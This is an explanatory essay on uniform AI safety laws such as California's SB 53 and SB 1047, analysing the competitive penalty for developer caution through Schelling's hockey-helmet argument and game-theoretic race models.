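# Uniform AI safety laws and the competitive cost of caution

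## What the argument claims and what it needs

Uniform AI safety laws put the same safety duties on every company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. California passed the first American law of this kind in 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and in 2026 companies and legislators proposed national versions. Supporters argue, among other things, that a company that holds back a model over a safety worry can lose ground to companies that release theirs, and that equal duties for all would remove that disadvantage.

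Suppose two companies, A and B, are each a week from releasing a new model. Final tests show that each model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A holds its model for three months while its staff repair and retest it. B adds a filter, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and releases on schedule. For three months, customers who want the newest model can buy only B's. Some of them build their products on it and never come back to A. A's investors and engineers notice. The next time A's tests turn up something worrying, the people deciding whether to delay the release will remember that the last delay lost the company customers.

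The penalty for caution is the revenue, customers, staff or technical lead that a developer loses to rivals when it alone delays or restricts a model for safety. The argument for a uniform law builds on this penalty in four steps.

1. Caution takes time, because testing and repair delay a release or narrow what the product can do.
2. Rivals that skip the delay pick up the customers and the staff.
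3. Each company sees this coming and takes less care than it would if it could count on the others to take the same care.
4. A rule that imposes the same delay on all of them removes that reason for cutting the work short.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that companies take less care than they would like. This claim is hard to check because it concerns what companies would do in a situation they have never been in. It also assumes that they want to be more careful. A common rule is only a constraint on a company that thinks the danger is small. A legislator who wants to impose the rule on such a company needs the ordinary justification for regulation, that other people would bear the harm.

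Many people in the industry describe their position in these terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that no single lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back. The petition is good evidence that this belief is common in the labs, but much weaker evidence of how much the pressure has reduced testing.

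### Terms used in the laws

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law applies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later refinement. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Computation is an imperfect measure of capability. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, called the threshold an acceptable starting point when it endorsed the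 bill, but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. Each law sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets them at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

An independent auditor may check whether a developer followed its framework or whether the framework is any good. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the California bill would have required a yearly audit, from 2030 on, of whether each large developer had followed its own protocol. A company with an undemanding protocol could have passed every year, and legislators removed even this requirement. Illinois went further in 2026 and enacted the country's first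 requirement for third-party safety auditors, as Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. SB 53 preempts rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress could likewise preempt state laws. States could still demand more of developers if Congress set a floor, but not if it set a ceiling. A ceiling would give the whole country one rule, which fits the competitive argument, but it would also prevent states from strengthening a rule that Congress had made too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, warned that Congress could displace state laws at once while the tests and qualified assessors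 that the federal system needs take years to build. If that happened, developers would meanwhile be subject to neither state laws nor a working federal system.

### Binding oneself and binding rivals

A rule can hold a company to its own earlier decision, and it can also change what the company's rivals will do. People who argue for these laws often fail to distinguish between these two effects.

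A company's leaders may decide during a calm period that they will stop if a model shows some dangerous ability, and write this down because they know they will be under pressure when the time comes. A press profile of Anthropic, copied on Readwise, describes such a moment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release, competitors were rushing their own models to market, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. It was a bad time to slow down, but he had in effect promised to do so when he helped found the company four years earlier.

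A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes abandoning a chosen course. A published promise is a mild one, since a company that breaks it may lose some trust and perhaps some staff. But even if A keeps its promise, the promise does not bind B, which still releases on schedule. Caution therefore puts A at as large a disadvantage as before, and A is now more certain to suffer it. This is the reason for an escape clause, a passage in a safety framework that lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without similar ones.

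*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice leads others to follow. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is an executive's account of his own firm's influence, and he doesn't say how many practices were adopted or later dropped. The mechanism is still plausible, and it means that a promise can influence rivals, though it can't bind them. A practice that helps with recruiting is also easier for a company to adopt than a three-month delay, which mostly sends customers elsewhere.

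Amodei's own plan from two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is consistent with the limit. He committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. But he asked for coordination among companies on limits to the pace of development, and added that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Companies could try to bind one another by contract or pact. The lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked them to do so in September 2026, while insisting that a pact would not replace legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but he questions whether the industry should set and enforce its own rules. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.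 A common slowdown tends to preserve the companies' relative positions, so the leader has the most to gain from one. That is a reason to have legislators write the rule, though they too will hear most from the companies with the most at stake.

A law can do both jobs by making it expensive for A to go back on its decision and imposing the same expense on B. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 53, relied on this reasoning while the bill awaited the governor's signature. In the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, his office listed safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and stated that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". On a level playing field, all competitors bear the same duties, so none gains by skipping them. In 2024, his office had made part of the same case for an earlier bill,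 SB 1047, which it presented as codifying promises the largest companies had already made.

A law that turns companies' existing safety promises into duties stops them from weakening their practices and requires more of any company that promised and did little. Anthropic gave the first effect as its reason for supporting SB 53, saying that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. But a company that wants to be more careful than the existing promises require must still act alone and bears the full competitive disadvantage.

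### Four conditions

For a common rule to remove the penalty for caution, four things have to hold, here called coverage, content, enforcement and outside rivals.

Coverage means that the rule binds every close rival. Rivals' closeness matters more than their number. A developer two years behind will not take A's customers during a three-month delay, but one uncovered company at A's level can take nearly all of them. A threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, for example, would exempt a new company with rich investors and a very strong model but little revenue so far.

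As for content, the rule must require the costly step itself, not just disclosure, which costs much less. Under a law that requires only disclosure, A and B both publish their test results. A reports that it found a problem and is holding the model, while B reports that it found a problem, added a filter and released. Both have complied, and A still loses its customers. Publicity may embarrass B or give a legislator grounds to act later, which has some value, but it does not make up for the three months A lost. SB 53 was a disclosure bill of this kind. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, it set no particular standards and required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's endorsement likewise described a level playing field on which disclosure is mandatory.

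By June 2026 Amodei had gone further, proposing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold and that the government be able to block a release it finds unacceptably dangerous, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Such a rule would cover the costly step of holding back a model. But it also needs a test whose result everyone accepts, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that there are not yet agreed methods for measuring loss of control over an AI system, or even its ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Legislators can require disclosure without such methods, but they can't sensibly order a company to stop at a level of danger that nobody knows how to measure.

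Enforcement is adequate when a company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. If G is the gain from releasing early, p the chance that the state detects and punishes the breach, and F the fine, then a company that looks only at money will comply when p × F is larger than G. If B's three months are worth $600 million and p is one in three, the fine has to exceed $1.8 billion. Evaluators inside the company raise p, and Amodei presented them as the step that would let outsiders verify any promise about pace. A power to block the release lowers G instead, because a company that cannot sell the model gains little from finishing it early.

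The last condition is that developers beyond the law's reach must be too far behind to overtake those it covers during the delay. For an American law, these outside developers are mainly Chinese companies. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared a slowdown at home would give Chinese companies the lead, and that openly published models from China were closing the gap. A law can meet the other three conditions and still fail this one, and redrafting it will not help, because the gap between the countries depends on things outside the statute.

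### Spending a lead

Some advocates of caution hope to use that distance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued in January 2026 that if democracies deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, they gain a buffer of a few years in which to build AI more carefully. He relied on a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation to manage the race among companies within the democracies. His plan depends on that framework more than his brief mention of it suggests, because a company that slows down can still lose ground to domestic rivals even when its country is ahead.

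Suppose there are three American developers, A, B and C, with B one month behind A and C two months behind, and a foreign developer nine months behind A. All four advance at the same speed. If A alone stops for three months, it falls to third place, two months behind B. The country's lead over the foreign developer shrinks only from nine months to eight, but the lost month brings almost no benefit, because B now leads with whatever care it chose to take. A could have stopped for only one month without falling behind B. If all three stop together for three months, A stays in front, and the country uses three months of its lead for testing and repair and keeps the other six. If the country's lead had been two months at the start, the same stop would have put the foreign developer ahead.

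## The theory before the laws: hockey helmets and models of an AI race, 1973 to 2020

Economists worked out the argument for a common rule long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1969, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick, *Newsweek* looked at why professional ice hockey players still played without helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told the magazine that he knew it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

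The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with this story. The paper studies either-or choices that affect other people, such as whether to get vaccinated or carry a gun, and extends the prisoner's dilemma from two people to many. Each person has one choice that is best for him whatever the others do, but he does better when more of the others give that choice up. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down is in this position, because he would rather go without one and have his opponents wear them.

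Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together while everyone else carries on as before. A few shipowners can profitably pay for a lighthouse, however many others use its light for free. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, no group of whalers gains by limiting its catch. Delaying the release of an AI model looks more like whaling, because customers can go to a developer that didn't delay. Schelling also noted that the temptation to stay outside a whaling agreement can grow as more whalers join it, because the outsider then catches more whales. Likewise, the last developer outside an agreement on caution could have the most to gain from staying out.

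Schelling separated agreements that people keep without policing from those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. Driving on one side of the road is the first kind, because nobody gains by switching. Hockey players went without helmets both because they feared ridicule and because helmets might make them less effective. If ridicule were the only reason, the league could require helmets for a few seasons and then drop the rule, since by then a bare-headed player would be the odd one out. But if helmets made players less effective, they would stop wearing them as soon as the rule lapsed. The penalty for caution is like the second case. A developer that can win customers by skipping a test this year can do the same next year, so the rule has to stay in force.

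A compulsory rule can also change how onlookers interpret a choice. Schelling observed that a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look cowardly, while nobody thought a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league required. Investors might similarly take a company's voluntary delay as a sign that its model is in trouble. They would have less reason to think so if every developer had to wait.

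### What the league did

The National Hockey League (NHL) adopted a helmet rule ten years after Green's injury. According to Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020), the league ruled on 8 August 1979 that anyone who had signed his first professional contract after 1 June of that year must wear a helmet. Players with earlier contracts could sign a waiver to play without one. About 30 percent of players had worn no helmet in the 1978–79 season, and The Hockey News' *Helmet holdouts* reports that only a handful still played without one ten years later. According to the NHL, Craig MacTavish was the last of them.

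This history supports the argument only imperfectly. Seven in ten players already wore helmets before the league required anyone to. *Newsweek* had expected helmets to spread only through fear of injury or through a rule, so most of that increase must have come from fear or from a change of habit that the magazine did not foresee. The rule also exempted the players then competing with one another, so it provides no evidence of whether veterans would have welcomed being forced to wear helmets. Much of the later decline in bare heads may reflect their retirement.

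It is also unclear how many players wanted a rule, because the evidence is poor. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claimed that hockey players almost always favour one when they vote in secret, but Schelling's 1973 article reports no such vote. The Leafs Nation's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* gives evidence for the other side. It reports that Doug Wilson, who played for Chicago in 1979, said he disliked helmets and thought he played better without one. Schelling's argument requires only that a player could sensibly favour a rule he would not follow alone, and the anonymous player in *Newsweek* is an example.

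The analogy with AI is weak because the risk falls on different people. A player without a helmet risks his own head, while a developer that releases a dangerous model mostly endangers people who neither work for it nor buy from it. Players' preferences are therefore a fair guide to whether a helmet rule is worth having, but AI companies' preferences are a poor guide to how much testing the law should require. The companies could all be content with a level of care that leaves the public in serious danger.

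The league could also enforce its rule more easily than a legislature can enforce an AI safety law. Anyone in the arena could see whether a player was wearing a helmet, and a player couldn't escape the rule without leaving the NHL. Schelling warned that discipline usually depends on whether anyone can monitor individual choices. Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly a company has tested a model, and a developer abroad can sell to the same customers without following the American rule.

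### A game with numbers

Companies A and B from the earlier example are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and finish its tests, or hasty and release early. The numbers below show what each company gets, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

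If B is careful, A gets 6 from care and 8 from haste. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from care and 3 from haste. Haste therefore earns A 2 more whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful.

If the state fines haste and the expected fine (p × F in the previous section) is 2.5, A does better by being careful, whatever B does. If B is careful, haste earns A 5.5, less than the 6 it gets from care. If B is hasty, haste earns A 0.5, less than the 1 it gets from care. Any expected fine above 2 has this effect. But if the state catches only one breach in four, the fine itself must exceed 8, the full amount a hasty company earns against a careful one.

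When the fine is large enough, both companies are careful and neither pays it. Each gets 6 instead of 3, so both have a reason to support a law that could fine them.

A badly designed fine can leave a company worse off than no law would. With an expected fine of 1, haste is still the better choice, so each company ends up with 2 instead of 3 and the public gets no extra safety. If the law covers only A, with an expected fine of 2.5, A becomes careful and B does not. A's payoff then falls from 3 to 1, while B's rises from 3 to 8.

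The table includes only the companies' gains and losses. If mutual haste gave each company 7 instead of 3, both would prefer it to mutual care and would oppose the fine, even if the danger to everyone else were the same.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

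A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who succeeds when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, so the benefit of the cut is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an additional chance ε of causing a disaster if it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

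s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. When μ is small, cutting precautions affects who wins the race more than talent does, and the danger is high.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, because taking more would let the runner-up overtake it.

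With μ set at 1, so that the widest possible gap in talent counts for as much as dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column, the danger rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. It is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity is moderate, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

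Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when talent matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are five.

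The finding about knowledge complicates the case for having developers publish more. A company that learns from a rival's published results that it is close behind has a stronger reason to skip a test and overtake. But companies can already study the models their rivals sell, so keeping them ignorant of one another's progress is largely no longer an option. The race model also doesn't cover publishing safety practices, which is different from publishing capabilities.

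"Racing to the Precipice" suggested that teams merge, share discoveries, build trust or agree on common precautions. Its model has no regulator, but one is easy to add to the simplest case. With two teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capability, each team takes half the possible precautions. Each has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, an even chance that its AI works. If a safe win is worth 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. A rule that forced both to take complete precautions would raise that to 0.5, because each would still have an even chance of winning and the winner's AI would be sure to work. The basic argument for a uniform law is that it makes winning safer without changing either team's chance of winning.

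The assumptions favour that conclusion. The race has a single finishing line, and the winner loses everything in a disaster, so even the most reckless team has a strong private interest in safety. That interest is weaker for a company that releases a new model every few months and might survive an accident that harms other people.

### When a rule helps and when it slows useful work

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would improve the outcome of a race. In their model, developers earn a modest profit in each of many rounds and compete for a large prize at the end. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s, which here no longer stands for safety. But with probability p, a developer that always skips precautions loses everything it has earned. Outsiders may also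 catch an unsafe developer in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more. They wanted to know which conduct would spread, and whether that conduct would leave the developers best off if all of them adopted it.

When the race is short and the final prize dwarfs the profits along the way, two thresholds decide the matter. Developers as a group do better if all are safe when

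p > 1 − 1/s

but safe conduct spreads through imitation only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. The range between them is the "dilemma zone", where all would gain from safety but unsafe conduct still takes over.

This follows from the payoffs at a 60 percent risk. If the prize is worth 1, averaged over the length of the race, two safe developers share it and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, which raises each share to 0.75, but they have only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so each can expect 0.3. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize early and can expect 0.6, while the safe one gets nothing. These payoffs have the same order as the 6, 3, 8 and 1 in the earlier table, and a rule that made both developers safe would help both.

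At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe developers can expect 0.6 each, while two safe ones still get 0.5 each. Forcing them to be safe would only slow work that benefits them both. Han and colleagues call this low-risk region the innovation zone and warn that regulation there would reduce welfare. At a 90 percent risk, safe conduct spreads on its own, so a rule would change little.

Part of the dilemma zone needs less policing than the rest. At a 70 percent risk, a developer whose rival is safe gets 0.5 if it is also safe and 0.45 if it is unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, the developer gets nothing if it is safe and 0.225 if it is unsafe. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other. This resembles Schelling's road, where drivers need only be confident that others will keep to the same side. A credible rule could give developers that confidence even if the fines were small.

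In a very long race, the profits along the way matter more than the final prize. Safe developers and those that copy their rival's last move then tend to prevail, partly because they have time to respond to an unsafe rival. Over some range of low risks, developers are more cautious than is good for them as a group, and the authors conclude that policy there should encourage speed. Monitoring also has more effect in a long race, because in a short one an unsafe developer can lose the profit from a few rounds and still collect the prize. A fine based on current revenue could fail for the same reason if a company expects an early release to make it dominant.

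When more than two developers compete in a short race, the dilemma zone grows and the region where safe conduct spreads by itself disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins. This is consistent with the previous section's concern about coverage.

But welfare in this model means the average payoff of the developers. In the main version a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, and in an extension it also hurts the other racers, but neither version counts harm to the public. Suppose that each disaster also did the public harm equal to 3.5 times what a safe developer earns. With s = 1.5, universal care would then be better for society above a risk of 10 percent, not 33 percent. In much of the innovation zone, companies would still want speed but the public would need a rule. The warning about slowing useful work still applies at very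 low risks, but locating the boundary requires estimates of both the risk and the harm to outsiders. The model is theoretical partly because its authors had no easy access to data on the race.

### Punishing haste or rewarding care

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets developers in the model respond to one another's conduct. Some safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share work with it. Others speed up a safe rival by offering knowledge or staff. Either response slows the developer that makes it.

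In the dilemma zone, punishment usually suppressed unsafe conduct at least as well as reward did. Even crude punishment could work. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, and enough to stop both, punishers still had the advantage over unsafe developers throughout the zone. Reward did better only when it took a lot from the giver and gave the recipient much more.

Rewards also have a weakness. A safe developer that accepts help and gives none does better than one that gives it, so helpers become rare. Before then, they can still help safe developers displace unsafe ones. If s = 1.5 and a reward adds 1 to the recipient's speed and subtracts 0.5 from the giver's, developers that reward one another have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 67 percent. Safe developers that don't exchange rewards need a risk above 78 percent.

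The two incentives differed most when the risk was low. In that case, highly effective punishment suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off, but rewards did not. The authors therefore preferred rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when there is good reason to think the danger is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

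This advice applies only partly to legislation. In the paper, competitors impose the sanctions and fall behind while doing so. A state can fine a company without slowing down the careful ones, which removes one of the main drawbacks of punishment, but it still risks punishing the wrong conduct. The paper's measure of welfare, like the earlier model's, leaves out the public. Counting harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for sanctions at lower levels of risk.

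### Safety as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, moved the discussion from abstract teams to companies. They treated safety as a collective action problem, like the game between A and B, and asked what would help AI companies cooperate. By cooperation they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which they stressed companies could do while still competing on research and products. They also pointed out that some collective action problems among companies are good for everyone else. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one.

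Askell and colleagues' argument depends on an advantage to being first, and they acknowledged that there may not be one. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responds, and some studies find that they often do better. If that were true of AI, the penalty for caution would be small and most of the pressure to race to the bottom would disappear. They presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic case, in which being first is an advantage.

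They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of these correspond to numbers in the game between A and B. Companies cooperate more readily when they gain a lot from mutual care (the 6), when a careful company loses little if its rival rushes (the 1), when rushing past a careful rival gains little (the 8), and when mutual haste is bad for everyone (the 3). The fifth condition is trust. With these numbers, trust makes no difference, because A does better by rushing even if it is certain B will be careful. If the 8 fell to 5, A would want to be careful whenever it expected B to be, so cooperation would depend on trust. The authors proposed that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to suitable oversight and reward adherence to safety standards.

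Askell and colleagues wrote that companies in most industries have three kinds of outside incentive to make safe products. Customers avoid or pay less for products they think unsafe, and a bad accident damages a company's reputation. People who are harmed can sue. Regulators can demand precautions and punish companies that neglect them. Askell and colleagues credited the combination of these pressures with preventing a race to the bottom among drug companies, which also have a great deal to gain from reaching the market first.

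They expected all three to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex machine learning system any better than airline passengers can judge the software in an aircraft. Customers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but this is a bad way to learn when accidents are catastrophic or irreversible. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product and so can't punish the company by switching to a competitor.

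Liability also has limits. A company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a disaster whose cost would exceed its assets and insurance. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are so diffuse that courts couldn't easily assign them to one company. If a single advance put one company years ahead, customers and courts might react too late to influence it. In that case, the authors thought, precautions before release, through industry self-regulation or international oversight, might work better than penalties afterwards.

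That seems to favour regulation, but they doubted it would be easy to do well. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and even developers struggle to predict how their systems will fail. A regulator that cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax. Rules that change slowly may not keep up with systems that act faster than people can respond, and badly designed rules can discourage innovation or even increase the danger. The authors also thought that AI companies could usually relocate easily, so a country that tightened its rules might start a contest among governments to attract them instead of making development safer. A government that regulated alone would then be at a competitive disadvantage, much like a company that is more careful than its rivals.

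## SB 1047 in 2024: a duty of care and a split among the companies

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have made some of this caution compulsory. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe and let the state sue those that did not. The Assembly approved it by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Brice (2024) wrote in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that, with no federal law in place, the bill would have set a de facto national standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

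### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

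The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

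Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write and adopt its own safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol would have had to cover tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

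Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had met all these duties, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit. A senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to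 cut that customer off.

Employees could report a violation, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The bill protected them even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the other rules. It also protected contractors and some unpaid advisers. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), legislators strengthened these provisions after Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had since removed those terms.

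The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop.

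### What the August amendments removed

Earlier versions were stricter. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill, and he listed the changes that Wiener made in mid-August. As Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments

- dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models
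- ended the penalty of perjury for false certificates of compliance
- limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat
- replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation
- freed anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from the duties of a developer.

Wiener added some requirements at the same time. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier text only required them to send to the regulator, and the state could have set binding rules for auditors. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly. The amendments did make the bill less effective at reducing the competitive disadvantage of caution. The earlier text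 would have let the state fine a company for skipping its tests, but under the final text a company that skipped them and caused no harm would have faced no civil penalty unless it had created an imminent threat.

### What liability would have done to a company in a hurry

In the example of companies A and B, whose new models could each help someone make a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have barred both from releasing their models while an unreasonable risk remained. B could still have decided that its filter reduced the risk enough, because each developer would have judged its own results first. But B would have had to keep a record of its tests, which an auditor would later have seen. If the model then helped someone carry out an attack, a court would have asked whether B had taken reasonable care.

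The bill gave the court four things to consider, none of them decisive: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The comparison with rivals matters most here, because it would have made A's three-month delay evidence against B. A's caution, which hurts only A without such a law, would also have raised what B could expect to pay after a disaster, so B's lawyers would have had a reason to recommend the same delay.

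In a letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that the bill would encourage companies to write protocols that work by tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol (Anthropic, 2024). He added that some companies still had no such policy and that others had been vague about theirs. The bill would have required every covered developer to have one.

But the comparison could also have protected careless companies. If every developer had a weak protocol, a company could have defended its own as no worse than the others. A court could still have found the whole industry careless, but the attorney general would have had no better protocol to cite. Companies might also have promised less in their protocols, because a court would have considered whether they kept their promises.

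SB 1047 came closer than SB 53 to meeting the content condition, because it banned outright the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarized most of the bill's requirements as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the rules on protocols but omits the ban. The ban's weakness was that nobody had defined "unreasonable", so developers would have had to guess how a court would apply the word to tests that experts disputed.

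Enforcement was weaker. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million if B had spent $1 billion on computing, and about $10 million for a model just above the cost threshold. In the earlier example, releasing three months early was worth $600 million to B, so even a certain penalty would not have deterred it.

Damages could have been much larger. Suppose that B's haste added a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $60 billion. If B expected to pay the full amount, its expected cost would equal the $600 million it gained. But few companies could pay $60 billion, and B might hope that a court would find that it had been careful or fail to trace the disaster to its model.

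A court order against release would have deterred B more, but the attorney general would have had difficulty learning of a dangerous model in time to seek one. The bill gave developers up to 30 days after release to submit their first statement of compliance, so the attorney general would often have depended on an employee to report the danger before release. Calvin also noted that California courts issue such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

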